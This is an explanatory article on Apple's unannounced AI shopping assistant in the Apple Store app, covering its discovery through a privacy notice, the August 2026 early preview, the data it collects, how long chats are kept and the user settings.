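# Apple's AI shopping assistant in the Apple Store app

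## What was reported in July 2026, and which Apple shop it concerns

Apple's virtual shopping assistant is an AI chatbot that helps people choose and buy Apple products in the Apple Store app, where Apple sells its own hardware. The public first learned of it on 22 July 2026, when reporters noticed a new passage in the app's privacy notice. On 24 August, some iPhone users found the chatbot in the app, labelled "early preview", according to MacRumors' *Apple Store App Rolling Out 'Early Preview' of New Shopping Assistant* (2026). Apple had not announced the chatbot, and many MacRumors staff could not access it.

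Some July coverage placed the assistant in the App Store, which is separate from the Apple Store app. Apple has given no sign that the assistant will appear in the App Store.

A shopping chatbot normally runs on a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text so that it can reply to what a user types. The chatbot connects the model to the shop's information about its products, and sometimes about the customer, so that people can ask for what they want in ordinary sentences. According to Cult of Mac's *Apple Store app might soon get an AI shopping assistant*, these chatbots usually answer questions about products, compare them, recommend ones that suit the shopper's needs and find the right accessory or configuration.

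### Two apps with similar names

The Apple Store app is a shop for physical goods, including, according to Apple, iPhones, iPads, Macs, watches and compatible accessories. Customers can also use it to track an order, call or text a human Specialist, book a session at a nearby store, or scan and pay for an accessory in a store.

The App Store is a marketplace for software, where people download apps and games and buy subscriptions inside them. Most of these apps and games come from developers other than Apple.

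The assistant belongs to the Apple Store app, not the App Store. The names differ by two letters, and a single sign-in covers both apps. iPhone owners also have to download the Apple Store app from the App Store, according to Apple's help pages. But Apple keeps a separate privacy notice for each app, and the passage about the assistant is in the Apple Store app's notice, under the heading "Virtual Shopping Assistant". It begins "Where the Apple Store app virtual shopping assistant is available", and the only setting it mentions is in that app. All of this was still in the version dated 17 November 2026, although Apple had by then reworded the sentence about sharing chats with outside companies.

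The other notice, Apple's *App Store & Privacy*, has no passage on a shopping assistant in the version dated 11 May 2026. That date is more than two months before the July reports, so the absence would prove little by itself. The main evidence for which shop the reports concern is the explicit wording in the Apple Store app's notice.

### The passage and the missing switch

MacRumors, a news site that follows Apple closely, published the first report, *Apple Store App Getting AI Shopping Assistant*. It quoted most of the passage and concluded that the app would gain a chat window for questions about Apple products. Apple had listed the data it would use, including account information and location, and said it would save transcripts and share chats with unnamed partners. The chat window was not live, though MacRumors thought Apple might already be testing it with some users.

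9to5Mac, another Apple news site, followed within hours with *Apple Store app may soon get an AI-powered shopping assistant*. The article credits MacRumors with the find but quotes Apple at greater length, including a sentence MacRumors left out. In that sentence, Apple tells users they can go to Account, then Settings, then Chat Improvements to choose whether their chats help improve the assistant.

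AppleInsider, a third Apple news site, looked for that switch and found that the app did not have it. PYMNTS reported this in *Apple to Add Virtual Shopping Assistant to App Store* (2026), a summary of the AppleInsider story that came out the next day. PYMNTS added that Apple had updated the Apple Store app on 22 July and that the new version had no sign of the chat tool either.

The missing switch is better evidence of an unreleased product than the rest of the passage. A company might write loosely about chat features it has not built, to keep its options open, but it is much less likely to direct customers to a particular menu item before anyone has designed the menu.

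9to5Mac also expected, on thinner evidence, that the assistant would launch in select countries, perhaps English-speaking ones first. It based this on the notice's wording, apparently the phrase "where … is available". Apple's lawyers use such phrases freely. For example, the App Store notice says "where available" after mentioning advertising in Apple's Stocks app. The guess may be right, since Apple offers the Apple Store app only in some countries, but the test did not confirm it. A day after the first sightings, TechRepublic's *Apple Tests AI Shopping Assistant in Store App* (2026) reported that Apple had not named the regions or the conditions for access.

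Although Apple guards its launches carefully, it has little choice about revealing one in a privacy notice. Data protection laws, including the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, generally require a company to tell people what data it collects from them by the time it collects it. Apple therefore has to publish the notice before the first customer types a question, even if that customer belongs to a small test group. The notice is on a public website, where anyone can compare it with an older copy.

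### How good a guide the Support Assistant was

A year earlier, Apple's Support Assistant, a chatbot for technical problems, also became known before Apple announced it. TechRadar's *I used to work at the Apple Store* recounts that Aaron Perris, a MacRumors contributor, first found references to it in code. Apple then published terms of use for it, dated 15 July 2025, the same day it updated the Apple Support app.

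On 5 August 2025, MacRumors' *Apple Support App to Offer New ChatGPT-Like Feature* drew attention to those terms. The site believed the chatbot had not launched yet, noted that Apple had updated its legal pages ahead of launches before, and asked readers to report if they found it. At 9:45 a.m. Pacific time that day, 21 days after the date on the terms, MacRumors added that an "Early Preview" had reached some users.

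Customers first saw the shopping assistant on 24 August 2026, 33 days after the report of 22 July. The waits were roughly similar in length, and in each case Apple published a legal text around the time of an app update, made no announcement, and let a small number of customers come across a chatbot labeled "Early Preview".

The two figures have slightly different starting points, however. The 21 days run from the date Apple put on a document, while the 33 days run from the day journalists noticed a passage. That difference is probably small, because TechRepublic also dates Apple's disclosure to 22 July. The end of each interval is less certain, because a first sighting is only the first one that somebody made public. The evidence for the shopping assistant came from users. *Apple Store app is testing an AI shopping assistant* (Miller, 2026) pointed to a post on X and showed an image from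 a person who goes by ShrimpApplePro. Others may have had the chatbot earlier without reporting it.

The precedent looks quite different when measured from MacRumors' story about the Support Assistant's terms, because the first confirmed user appeared within hours. The earlier case therefore gave good reason in July 2026 to expect a test soon, and one followed, but it was not enough to predict whether the test would come in a day or a month. One case is also a small sample, and legal passages that lead to no product are unlikely to get a follow-up story.

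The Support Assistant's slow rollout is the more useful guide for anyone waiting to use the shopping assistant. MacRumors reported in July 2026, almost a year after the Support Assistant first appeared, that it had still not reached everyone. (Cult of Mac dates its arrival to February 2026, but the MacRumors update from August 2025 is better evidence because it was written as users were finding the feature.) Apple did widen its reach in the meantime. Apple's *Support Assistant Terms of Use* (2026), in force since March, cover the chatbot online, in apps and over the phone, but still confine it to technical support. That left customers without an Apple chatbot for advice on what to buy.

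Apple was also giving its sales staff an assistant. In February 2026 MacRumors' *Apple Launching New 'Sales Coach' App* (2026) described an internal app for staff at Apple's stores and authorised resellers, with a chatbot to follow in a later update. Employees would be able to ask it about the iPhone Air's main features, for example, or how the Mac's Instant Hotspot works. By July Apple had added the chatbot, which according to 9to5Mac draws its answers from official training materials. A version for shoppers was an obvious next step, which made the reading of the privacy notice more plausible than the text alone did. This does not show that the staff chatbot and the shopping assistant share any technology, and in February MacRumors could not establish whose language model the staff tool used.

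### How the assistant ended up in the wrong shop

PYMNTS, which covers payments and commerce, wrongly put the assistant in the "App Store" in the headline of its 23 July story, in the opening sentence, and in a reference to Apple's "App Store privacy policy". The text it quoted from that policy begins with "Where the Apple Store app", and its own reporters also used the correct name when they described the missing switch and the update of 22 July.

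The available evidence suggests that the mistake did not start with AppleInsider, whose story PYMNTS was summarising. The address of that story, which PYMNTS linked to, contains the words "apple-store-app-virtual-shopping-assistant". This is the right app, although the address can't show everything the article said. A month later, AppleInsider's *AI assistant is rolling out to the Apple Store app on iOS* (2026) also used the right name.

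Like PYMNTS, Cult of Mac confused the Apple Store app with the App Store. It used the correct name in its headline, but illustrated the story with the App Store's logo, wrote "Apple App Store app" in the caption, and said the assistant was not yet publicly available "in the Apple App Store". Other reports, including The Next Web's *Apple's privacy policy reveals an AI shopping assistant is coming*, did not make this mistake.

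In the Apple Store app, the assistant mostly helps people choose among Apple's own products, much as a salesperson in an Apple shop does. A chatbot in the App Store would have to choose among the products of many competing developers, on a marketplace that Apple runs.

The business context PYMNTS gave fits the Apple Store app well. The outlet cited its own survey research, in which 37% of retailers said they planned to invest in AI shopping assistants over the next three years, more than for any other digital capability. The research also found that 47% of online shoppers had used some form of AI during their latest purchase. Visa Acceptance Solutions, which sells payment services to merchants, commissioned the study and has an interest in the subject. Still, the figures help explain why a company with a large retail business would want such a tool.

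### What the App Store did introduce

The App Store did get a new recommendation feature in 2026, which may have made the wrong version of the story easier to believe. On 8 June, Apple (2026) announced Personalized Collections, groups of apps it selects for each user, and App Notes, short explanations of why it chose an app. They appear on the store's Apps, Games and Search tabs and change as the user downloads and uses other apps. Apple began with English-language users in the United States. By early December, according to Apple's *What's new in App Store*, the collections were available in select countries and regions for a limited number of apps.

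In the App Store, Apple uses a person's past behaviour, such as searches, downloads and purchases, to work out what may interest them. The user does not describe a need and cannot ask a follow-up question. Another feature uses language models to condense users' reviews of an app into a short paragraph, but the user only reads the result. Apple included no chat assistant in its June announcement or its December list of new features. Apart from the mislabelled July stories, there appear to be no reports of one for the App Store.

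The privacy dispute over Personalized Collections concerns the App Store, not the Apple Store app. Mysk, a team of security researchers, examined the data that the App Store sends to Apple's servers. "They record every tap and there's no way to turn it off," Mysk wrote on 9 June, in a post that Cult of Mac quoted. Mysk added that the records were detailed enough for Apple to calculate how fast a person types.

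BGR's *Apple Has Been Recording Your Every Move On The App Store* (2026) wrongly presented the logging as something Apple had just begun. Popular Science's *Apple knows exactly how much you use its apps* describes an earlier study in which Mysk found much the same logging, and in which switching off the iPhone's analytics setting made no difference to what Apple collected. BGR also wrongly told readers that they could not opt out of personalised recommendations. Apple's App Store notice explains how to turn them off in the user's account settings.

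Mysk's own objection is narrower, and that setting does not address it. Turning off recommendations stops Apple from using the records to personalise the store, but not from making them. In the same notice, Apple acknowledges that it collects information about what people search for, view and download in the App Store. It offers a way to reset the identifier attached to these usage records but describes no way to turn off the collection. According to BGR, Mysk also pointed out that people who dislike Apple Music's privacy options can switch to Spotify, while most iPhone owners have nowhere else to get their apps.

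The Apple Store app differs in both respects. An Analytics setting lets users opt out of providing information about how they use the app. They can also buy the same iPhone without the app, on Apple's website, by telephone or in a store.

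## What the assistant does in the Early Preview

Most of what the public knows about the Early Preview comes from a screenshot that ShrimpApplePro posted on X and the press reports that followed. Those reports draw on one another. For example, TechRepublic took its description of the suggested questions from 9to5Mac, and iPhone in Canada's *Apple Quietly Testing New AI Assistant Inside Apple Store App* credits MacRumors. The reports agree about the opening screen, but none of them quotes an answer from the assistant.

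### Opening the chat

The Apple Store app normally has a magnifying glass in the bottom right corner that opens product search. People in the test see a speech bubble with two sparkles there instead. PhoneArena's *Some iPhone users get new Apple Store app virtual shopping assistant preview* suggests using the icon to check for access, since anyone who still sees the magnifying glass does not have the assistant.

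Tapping the speech bubble opens a page where customers can search for a product or start a chat, according to Miller in *Apple starts testing AI shopping assistant in the Apple Store app*. Testers therefore keep the old search but see the chatbot whenever they search, which makes it much more prominent than it would be in a help menu.

The chatbot introduces itself as "your virtual shopping assistant" and invites questions about Apple products, existing orders and "connecting with a specialist". Customers can type a question or tap one of six prompts. According to iClarified's *Apple Tests Early Preview of AI Shopping Assistant in Apple Store App* (2026), the prompts cover Apple's newest products, the value of an old device, carrier deals, choosing an Apple Watch, monthly payments for an iPhone, and the differences between iPads.

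Small print on the page warns that answers may be inaccurate and that Apple may keep a transcript.

The assistant's greeting mentions existing orders, but none of the prompts do. PhoneArena describes a timeline that tracks an order from processing to delivery, but doesn't make clear whether the timeline appears in the chat or on the app's regular order page.

The greeting also mentions a way to reach a Specialist, Apple's name for its sales staff, but no report shows what happens when a customer uses it. The app already let customers contact Specialists by call, text or one-way video call. AppleMagazine reported that version 5.24 added the video calls, at first only for customers in the United States. The assistant may pass customers to one of these services. There is no evidence on whether the Specialist can read the chat so far, which would save the customer from explaining everything again.

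iPhone in Canada also expects the assistant to guide buyers through hardware configurations and check whether a nearby store has a product for pickup. Both would be natural features for a shop. Neither is in the greeting or the prompts, though, so they look like the reporter's inference.

### What a correct answer to each prompt needs

Apple has not described how the assistant works internally, but answering each prompt requires certain information, whatever software Apple uses. This section analyzes those requirements, not Apple's design.

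A language model is trained on text up to a cut-off date, so it cannot reliably supply a price that changed last week. Shopping chatbots usually handle this by adding current information from the shop's records to the customer's question before the model replies. Facts about the customer have to come from the customer's account or the chat.

"Compare iPad lineup" is probably the easiest prompt, since the answer is almost entirely in Apple's catalogue. The assistant would need the current models, prices and specifications, and nothing from the customer. It would still need to compare the specifications one by one, because a more expensive product is not necessarily better in every respect. On Apple's US shop page, for example, the iPhone Air costs $1,099, $200 more than the iPhone 17, and has a larger screen. But Apple rates it for 27 hours of video playback, against 30 for the iPhone 17,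 and it lacks the ultra-wide camera.

The answer to "Latest Apple products" also depends on the catalogue, but here the date matters much more. On 9 September, sixteen days after the first sightings of the assistant, Apple (2026) announced the iPhone 18 Pro, which made any August list of the latest products out of date. Customers could not order the phone until 12 September or receive it until 18 September, and in 20 countries it arrived a week later. A good answer would also depend on the customer's country, and would distinguish what Apple had announced from what the customer could buy.

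"Help me choose a Watch" is the prompt most like a conversation with a salesperson, and it has no single correct answer. The catalogue supplies the models and prices, which start at $249 in the United States, but the choice depends on things only the customer can say, such as their budget, whether the watch is for diving or counting steps, and whether it needs its own cellular connection. The assistant would be guessing if it recommended a model without asking any questions. It would also have to check that the watch works with the customer's iPhone.

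"Find my trade-in value" is about the credit Apple gives for an old device. According to Apple's British trade-in page, the value depends on the device, model, manufacturer and condition, and customers have to answer a few questions. Apple's Hong Kong page adds that an accurate value for an iPad, Mac or Apple Watch also requires the serial number. The app may be able to identify the iPhone it is running on, since Apple lists device identifiers among the data it uses. But the customer may want to trade in a different phone, and an identifier doesn't show whether the screen is cracked.

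Apple also changes its trade-in values often. It changed them four times in the United States in 2026, according to *Apple Trade In Values for October 2026* (2026), a guide from RefurbMe, which lists refurbished devices. The August and September changes moved iPhone values in opposite directions, so an assistant using figures only a few weeks old would have promised customers too much.

"Explain carrier offers" probably needs the most information from outside Apple. Apple's US financing page advertises up to $1,200 in credit from AT&T or T-Mobile and up to $1,020 from Verizon, all with a trade-in. Many conditions apply. Android Authority reported that Verizon customers can get $1,020 off an iPhone 18 Pro if they upgrade an existing line, or $1,200 if they add a new one. The old phone must have been active on an account for at least 60 days, and Verizon pays the credit in monthly instalments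 over three years. T-Mobile's discount depends on the customer's plan. PhoneArena found that three plans qualified for the largest discount, while customers on the next group of plans got $930.

The assistant would therefore have to look up the carrier's current terms and find out which carrier and plan the customer has, whether they want a new line, and what phone they would trade in. A full explanation would also mention that an iPhone financed through one of these carriers stays locked to that carrier until the customer pays it off.

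To answer a question about "iPhone monthly payments", the assistant needs several sets of Apple's financing rules, because the monthly amount depends on how the customer pays. Customers with an Apple Card, Apple's credit card, can spread the price of an iPhone over 24 months without interest. The carriers' plans run for 36 months, also without interest. Apple Upgrade, a leasing programme that Apple offers with the payments company Klarna, lets customers rent an iPhone for 12 or 24 months. Customers can also choose a pay-later service such as Affirm or Klarna at checkout.

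### A worked example with US prices

Suppose a customer in the United States wants an iPhone 18 Pro, has an iPhone 16 Pro in good condition to trade in, and plans to pay with an Apple Card. The cheapest iPhone 18 Pro has 256GB of storage and costs $1,199. Apple offers up to $510 in credit for the old phone, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple updates trade-in values following 'Surprise and Shine' event, lowers iPhone payouts* (2026). On a monthly plan, Apple takes the credit off the purchase price.

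The calculation has two steps, leaving out sales tax:

- $1,199 − $510 = $689
- $689 ÷ 24 months = about $28.70 a month

Without the trade-in, the customer would pay $49.95 a month, which is the figure that Apple advertises.

The arithmetic is trivial. The difficulty for a chatbot lies in collecting the right inputs, some from Apple's records and some from the customer:

| Input | In this example | Where the assistant would get it |
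|---|---|---|
| New phone and storage | iPhone 18 Pro, 256GB | Ask the customer |
| Price | $1,199 | Look up in the catalogue |
| Old phone | iPhone 16 Pro | Ask, or suggest the phone in use and have the customer confirm it |
| Condition of the old phone | Good | Ask the customer |
| Trade-in credit | Up to $510 | Look up in the current trade-in list |
| Way of paying | Apple Card | Ask the customer |
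| Length and interest | 24 months at 0% | Look up in the financing rules |

A mistake in any row changes the answer. Until 9 September, Apple offered up to $630 in trade-in credit for the same iPhone 16 Pro. If the assistant still used that figure, it would quote $23.70 a month, which is $5 too low, and nothing in the reply would look wrong to the customer. If it assumed 256GB when the customer wanted 512GB, which costs $200 more according to Cult of Mac, its quote would be more than $8 below the correct monthly payment of about $37.04.

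The result is an estimate even if every input is correct. Customers who trade in by post describe the phone's condition themselves, and Apple checks it on arrival. According to RefurbMe, Apple charges the difference if the phone is in worse condition than described. A careful assistant would therefore present the $28.70 as the lowest likely payment and explain what could raise it.

How the customer pays can matter more than the trade-in. If the same customer upgraded through Verizon and qualified for the full $1,020 credit, the phone would cost $179 over 36 months, or about $4.97 a month. But the customer would also have to pay for an eligible plan and could not take the phone to another carrier for up to three years. A lease from $34.99 a month has lower payments than the $49.95 instalments, but after 24 months the customer has paid about $840 and must return the phone. Someone who asks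 only about monthly payments could easily choose badly if the assistant answered with a single number.

### What the app offered before

Apple has tried to personalise the Apple Store app for a decade. MacRumors' *Revamped Apple Store iOS App With 'For You' Recommendations Now Live* reported in 2016 that the redesigned app recommended products and accessories based on customers' past purchases. One reader commented that the app had recommended an iPad Pro they already owned and confirmed the return of a watch they had never sent back. A single complaint does not show how often this happened, but it illustrates that customers cannot easily correct recommendations based on purchase records. In a chat, the reader could at least have said that they already owned the iPad.

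Four years later, Apple added a "For You" tab that showed a customer's orders, devices, reservations and suggested accessories. According to MacRumors' *Apple Store App Now Offers iPhone Comparisons, New 'For You' Tab*, the same update let customers compare a new iPhone with the one they owned. The assistant partly overlaps with these features, since it takes questions about orders and offers to compare products.

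Apple redesigned the For You tab in July 2024 and asked customers for permission to use more of their data. *Apple Store App Gets Overhaul With Revamped For You Section* (2024) quotes the request, which covered the customer's device, Apple account, Apple subscriptions and shopping activity in the Apple Store. Customers could decline. A separate tab, "Go Further", offered help setting up devices and listed free sessions at nearby stores.

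Customers could already track orders, compare phones, get a trade-in estimate and reach a Specialist in the app before the assistant arrived. The assistant adds a single place to ask for all of these in ordinary words, including questions that involve more than one of them. The worked example is one such question, because it combines a price, a trade-in and a payment plan. We don't know whether the assistant can combine the three in one reply, but that would be a better test of its usefulness than any of the six prompts alone.

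### Missing features and limited access

No report shows a customer paying inside the chat. TechRepublic noted that it was unclear whether the assistant could place an order or start a trade-in, or could only explain the options. The app already has a checkout and a trade-in form, so the assistant could simply link to them. Customers can notice a wrong price at an ordinary checkout before they pay, but they would have less chance to do so if the assistant placed the order itself.

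Apple has described the people with access only as "select users". iPhone in Canada implies that Apple chose them by account, but Apple has not confirmed this, and the choice could equally depend on the device, the region or chance. None of the August reports mentions a way to sign up. All the sightings were on iPhones, although the Apple Store app also runs on the iPad.

Apple appears not to have announced the assistant or released it to everyone by 5 December 2026. The iPhone 18 Pro launch in September would have been an obvious occasion, but Apple did not mention the assistant in its press release. Three of the six prompts concern topics Apple explained there at some length: instalments, trade-in credits, carrier deals and leases. Apple sent customers with questions about these topics to its website and stores.

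## What the assistant collects, how long chats are kept and what users can refuse

In its privacy notice for the Apple Store app, Apple lists five kinds of information that it collects and stores for the assistant's chat: account information, device identifiers, carrier information, chat information and, "where enabled", location data. Apple says it does this to personalise the chat, provide relevant replies and, if the user opts in, improve the assistant. The kinds of information and the reasons were unchanged in the November version of the notice.

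Apple does not define the five terms in that passage or say which questions each relates to. Its general privacy policy does explain some of them, and the prompts in the Early Preview suggest where each would be useful.

### What each kind of information could add

Apple (2025) defines account information in its general policy as the customer's Apple Account and related details, including the email address, age, account status and registered devices. The registered devices matter most for shopping because an assistant with access to this list could compare a new iPad with the customer's current one, or check that a watch works with their iPhone, without asking which devices they own.

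Order records don't clearly fit under "account information". The assistant invites questions about existing orders, and it needs those records to answer them unless it just sends people to the order page. But Apple's general policy puts purchases in a separate category, "transaction information", which Apple does not list for the assistant. Either Apple is using "account information" more broadly here, or the assistant gets order records under another part of the notice. The five listed items are therefore probably not everything it uses.

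Device identifiers include the serial number, which is unique to each device. Apple can use it to find the exact model, so a customer who isn't sure which iPhone they own would not have to look it up. In a passage about marketing emails, Apple says it may also use serial numbers to check whether a customer qualifies for certain trade-in offers.

Carrier information is the vaguest of the five. It might be only the name of the customer's mobile network, or it might include the plan. With the name alone, the assistant could leave out other carriers' offers, but it could not work out T-Mobile's discount, which depends on the plan. According to the general policy, customers can direct a carrier to share their account details with Apple for activation. There is no indication that the assistant can see those details.

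Chat information presumably covers both the customer's messages and the assistant's replies. It is the only one of the five that includes what the customer wants, such as a budget or a reason for buying. It is also the hardest to predict, because people can type anything. Someone choosing an Apple Watch might mention a heart condition, and that remark would be saved in the transcript with the rest of the chat. Apple describes no separate handling for such remarks.

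Location could help the assistant find a nearby store or a free session there. Customers can refuse the app access to their precise location, but Apple would still know roughly where they are, because it matches their IP address to a geographic region to prevent fraud.

### Recommendations in the rest of the app

Elsewhere in the app, Apple bases its recommendations on the customer's past purchases, connected devices, Apple services and subscriptions, and use of the app. It may recommend subscriptions, payment options and store sessions as well as products.

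Some recommendations are based on what the customer owns, so a person with a particular iPad might see a keyboard that fits it. Others are based on what other people bought. If many owners of that iPad also buy a certain stylus, the app can show the stylus to an owner who has never searched for one. Neither kind requires the customer to describe a need, and the second works even if Apple doesn't know why the two products go together.

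Apple also tailors the payment options it shows. It may consider whether the customer has joined a financing programme, uses Apple Pay or Apple Wallet, or has saved a credit card to their account. This information would be most useful for the prompt about monthly iPhone payments.

It is unclear whether the assistant uses all of this. If Apple's list of five items is complete, the assistant has access to a customer's registered devices but not their purchases, subscriptions or payment history. If the assistant is instead covered as a feature of the app, everything Apple says about personalising "your Apple Store app experience" applies to it too.

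The broader reading fits the text better. Apple does not exclude the assistant from the general passages, and the assistant would have trouble answering questions about orders from the five items alone, at least as Apple's general policy defines them. But the Early Preview could be using much less data than the privacy notice permits.

Someone with access could test whether the assistant uses device records by asking for an accessory without naming a device, then turning off the app's use of device information and asking again. A change in the answer would suggest that the assistant uses the records and follows the setting. The test would need repeating, since a language model can answer the same question differently each time. No reporter appears to have tried this.

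### What Apple does with a saved chat

Apple says in its privacy notice that it saves transcripts to let customers return to earlier chats, for "business analytics" and, if the user opts in, to improve the assistant.

Apple lists different purposes in the Early Preview's small print. According to the text Miller quoted, Apple may keep a transcript "to ensure quality and system performance, and to monitor for fraud". Unlike the notice's passage on the assistant, the small print mentions quality and fraud but not business analytics or improvement.

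The two lists may overlap more than they seem to. Apple does not explain "business analytics" for the shopping assistant, but in the terms for its Support Assistant, it says business analytics are used to ensure quality and evaluate customer satisfaction. If the phrase means the same in both places, the quality checks in the small print are part of the business analytics in the notice. Fraud monitoring is also consistent with the notice, because Apple says elsewhere in it that it uses "other interactions with the stores" to prevent fraud. Apple has good reason to watch for fraud in a chatbot that answers questions about orders, since somebody with a stolen phone could ask when a delivery will arrive.

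The Chat Improvements setting controls only whether Apple can use chats to improve the assistant. If a user declines, Apple still saves the transcript and can use it for business analytics, quality checks and fraud monitoring. Apple can also still share parts of the chat, after removing personal identifiers, with the outside companies that help produce the reply.

Apple can use business analytics to sell better whatever users choose under Chat Improvements. If the analytics showed that thousands of people had asked whether an iPad comes with a keyboard, for example, Apple could rewrite the product page or sell the two together. A MacRumors reader missed this distinction in the top-rated comment under the July story, joking about being glad to opt in and "help the company sell better".

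Checking quality is also hard to separate from improving the assistant. If Apple reviewed a chat and found that the assistant had quoted an old trade-in value, it would presumably correct the figure. That would improve the assistant even if the customer in that chat had refused to help improve it. Chat Improvements may be meant for something more specific, such as training a model on the conversations, but Apple has not defined it.

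In its general policy, Apple promises not to train its "foundational AI models" on users' private personal data. That promise concerns Apple's large general-purpose models and leaves open how Apple would use the chats of people who opt in. Apple might, for example, use them to rewrite the assistant's instructions or adjust a smaller shopping model.

Even so, users of the shopping assistant have more choice than users of Apple's other chat services. In the privacy notice for the Apple Support app, Apple says it uses chat information to improve the Support Assistant, and does not make this conditional on the user's consent. The app has an Improve Search switch, but Apple describes it as covering search data. In the notice for Message Apple, a service for getting support or buying products by message, Apple says it uses people's interactions to improve its models and mentions no setting for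 refusing.

### Whether Chat Improvements is opt-in or opt-out

News reports disagree about whether Chat Improvements is opt-in or opt-out. In July, The Next Web wrote that users could "toggle off" the setting and called the arrangement "Partial opt-out only". 9to5Mac wrote that month that users could "separately opt in", and TechRepublic also called it opt-in after the preview began. The relevant sentences in Apple's text stayed the same, so a change in wording does not explain the difference.

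The Next Web was right that the choice is partial, since the setting doesn't affect most uses of a chat. People can avoid the chat by not starting one, so the site's claim that users cannot fully opt out of the assistant is true only of the settings.

"Toggle off" is more doubtful because it implies that the switch is on by default. The Next Web published its story while the switch was still missing from the app, so the phrase probably doesn't describe a real screen. But Apple's own passage uses "if you opt in" twice, which would normally mean that Apple does not use a chat for improvement until the user agrees.

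The rest of the notice supports this reading. Apple tells users how to "opt out" when it describes personalised recommendations and the Analytics setting, but it uses the other phrase for improving the assistant. The difference is evidently deliberate.

At the top of the notice, Apple says it uses people's activity in the app to improve the app "subject to your consent". Further down, it tells people who don't want to provide this information to opt out under Analytics. The app may ask for consent first and offer the setting for people who change their minds, but Apple does not explain this. Chat Improvements could work the same way, with a question on the first screen and a switch to reverse the answer.

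Reporters also use "opt-in" loosely. In its report on the July 2024 redesign, MacRumors (2024) called Apple's data request "opt-in", although Apple had told customers "we'll collect and use data" and left them to change this in their account settings, which many people would call an opt-out. TechRepublic's description of Chat Improvements as opt-in is therefore weak evidence about how the switch works, especially as the article was summarising the privacy notice.

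Nobody appears to have reported the default setting on a phone that has the assistant. Based on the notice, Apple probably doesn't use chats to make improvements until the user agrees. People in the preview can check in the app's settings.

### How long Apple keeps the chats

Apple does not say how long it keeps the shopping assistant's transcripts. In the app's notice, it says only that it keeps personal data for as long as the original purpose or the law requires, and tries to make that period as short as possible. Customers cannot work out a deletion date from this, because the period depends on the purpose. A few months might be enough to let someone return to a chat about choosing a laptop, but Apple could want several years of transcripts for business analytics.

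Apple is more specific about some of its other services. The periods below come from the privacy notices for the Apple Support app, dated 1 June 2026, and for Message Apple, dated 17 February 2026. They do not apply to the shopping assistant.

| Service | Type of record | How long Apple keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Support Assistant | Chat transcripts | Up to eight years |
| Apple Support app | Other personal data from a session | Generally up to 25 days |
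| Apple Support app | Diagnostic logs | 30 days |
| Message Apple, Apple Store customers | Transcripts | At least two years for most customers |
| Message Apple, support customers | Transcripts | At least eight years for most customers |
| Shopping assistant | Chat transcripts | Not stated |

Apple keeps Support Assistant transcripts for up to eight years, so it could delete one after a month and still keep to that limit. For Message Apple, two years is the minimum, and Apple gives no maximum. Apple says it can keep support transcripts for 30 years in regions such as China.

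The long periods are partly for legal reasons. Apple says the law requires it to keep personal data from support cases for eight years, but it is unclear whether the same rules would cover a conversation about which iPad to buy. Message Apple's sales conversations are closer in subject, but people can use them to talk to human staff and buy products, so Apple may have reasons to keep them that don't apply to a chat about prices.

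Apple may keep some information longer than the chat transcripts. It may keep a customer's purchase history as a business record even after the customer closes their account or deletes the app. It also allows itself to use non-personal data for any purpose, and its general policy counts aggregated data as non-personal, so it could delete every chat and still keep a count of how many people asked about trade-ins.

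### Settings and data requests

Customers have several settings besides Chat Improvements. Most are in the Apple Store app, though Apple indicates some choices depend on the country.

| Setting | Where it is | What the customer can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Chat Improvements | Account > Settings in the app | Use of chats to improve the assistant |
| Your Devices | Account > Settings in the app | Use of device information for personalisation |
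| Your Services | Account > Settings in the app | Use of information about services for personalisation |
| Personalised recommendations | Account > Settings in the app | Recommendations in the app |
| Analytics | Account > Settings in the app | Use of app activity and past purchases to improve the app and Apple's services |
| Location | Settings > Apple Store on the iPhone | Access to precise location |

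Apple connects only two of these directly with the assistant. In its passage on the assistant, Apple names Chat Improvements and says it collects location data "where enabled". The Your Devices and Your Services settings should limit the information available to the assistant if it uses the same personalisation as the rest of the app, but Apple has not confirmed this. Turning off Your Devices may not stop Apple from collecting device identifiers for the chat, because Apple describes the setting as controlling how it uses the information.

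The name of the Analytics setting could mislead customers into thinking that turning it off stops Apple from saving the assistant's transcripts for "business analytics". Apple does not mention chats when it describes the setting, and it attaches no condition to using transcripts for this purpose.

The switch that turns off App Store recommendations also covers services such as Apple Books and Podcasts. Apple does not list the Apple Store app among them, so the switch may not affect the shopping assistant.

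Customers can withdraw their consent to Chat Improvements at any time under Apple's general policy, which also says they should not get worse service for using their privacy rights. Apple does not say what happens to chats it has already used. If it has trained a model on a chat, turning off the setting might not undo that.

People can also ask Apple for a copy of their data. They sign in to the Data and Privacy page, choose the categories they want and have 14 days to download the files once they are ready. In its instructions, Apple lists records of Apple Store and support transactions but not chats with the shopping assistant. The list is explicitly incomplete, so the chats may be included.

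There is a good argument that customers should be able to get the assistant's transcripts. Apple says it leaves out data that it does not store, cannot decrypt or cannot link to the customer's account. The transcripts are unlikely to fall into any of those groups, since Apple saves and analyses them and later shows them to the same customer. The Apple Store app's listing also includes "User Content" among the data Apple may link to a person's identity, although the listing covers the whole app and does not mention chats.

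If the download doesn't contain the chats, customers can ask for them through Apple's privacy contact form. People in the United States, Canada, Ireland and the United Kingdom can also email Apple for transcripts of their calls with its retail specialists.

None of the published descriptions of the assistant mentions a button for deleting a single chat. The self-service tools Apple describes let people temporarily deactivate their account or permanently delete it and its associated data, which is a drastic step for someone who only wants to remove one chat.

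The general policy also gives people a right to have personal data deleted, so a customer could ask Apple to erase only the chats. Apple may refuse if the law requires it to keep a transaction record, or if deletion would undermine its legitimate use of data against fraud. The second exception could apply to chats, because Apple lists fraud monitoring among its reasons for keeping transcripts. Customers with questions about the assistant can contact Apple's Data Protection Officer, and those unhappy with how Apple handles a request can complain to the relevant regulator.

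## What is sent to the outside companies that help write the replies

Apple shares some of what customers type with outside companies that help write the assistant's replies. In the Apple Store app's privacy notice, Apple says it removes personal identifiers, such as email addresses and serial numbers, before sharing "elements of the transcript" with what it calls technical providers. It does not name these companies or say how many there are.

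### The path of one message

Apple describes the whole process in one sentence, which confirms the main steps. The other steps are inferences from what the assistant has to do.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| The customer types a message | Seen in the Early Preview |
| The message reaches Apple's servers | Inferred, since Apple saves the chats |
| Apple removes personal identifiers | Stated by Apple, without the method |
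| Apple sends parts of the transcript to technical providers | Stated by Apple, without saying which parts |
| A provider's language model generates the wording of a reply | Apple states the purpose; the language model is an inference |
| The reply goes back to Apple, which may check it or add details | Inferred |
| The customer sees the reply | Inferred, since no report quotes one |

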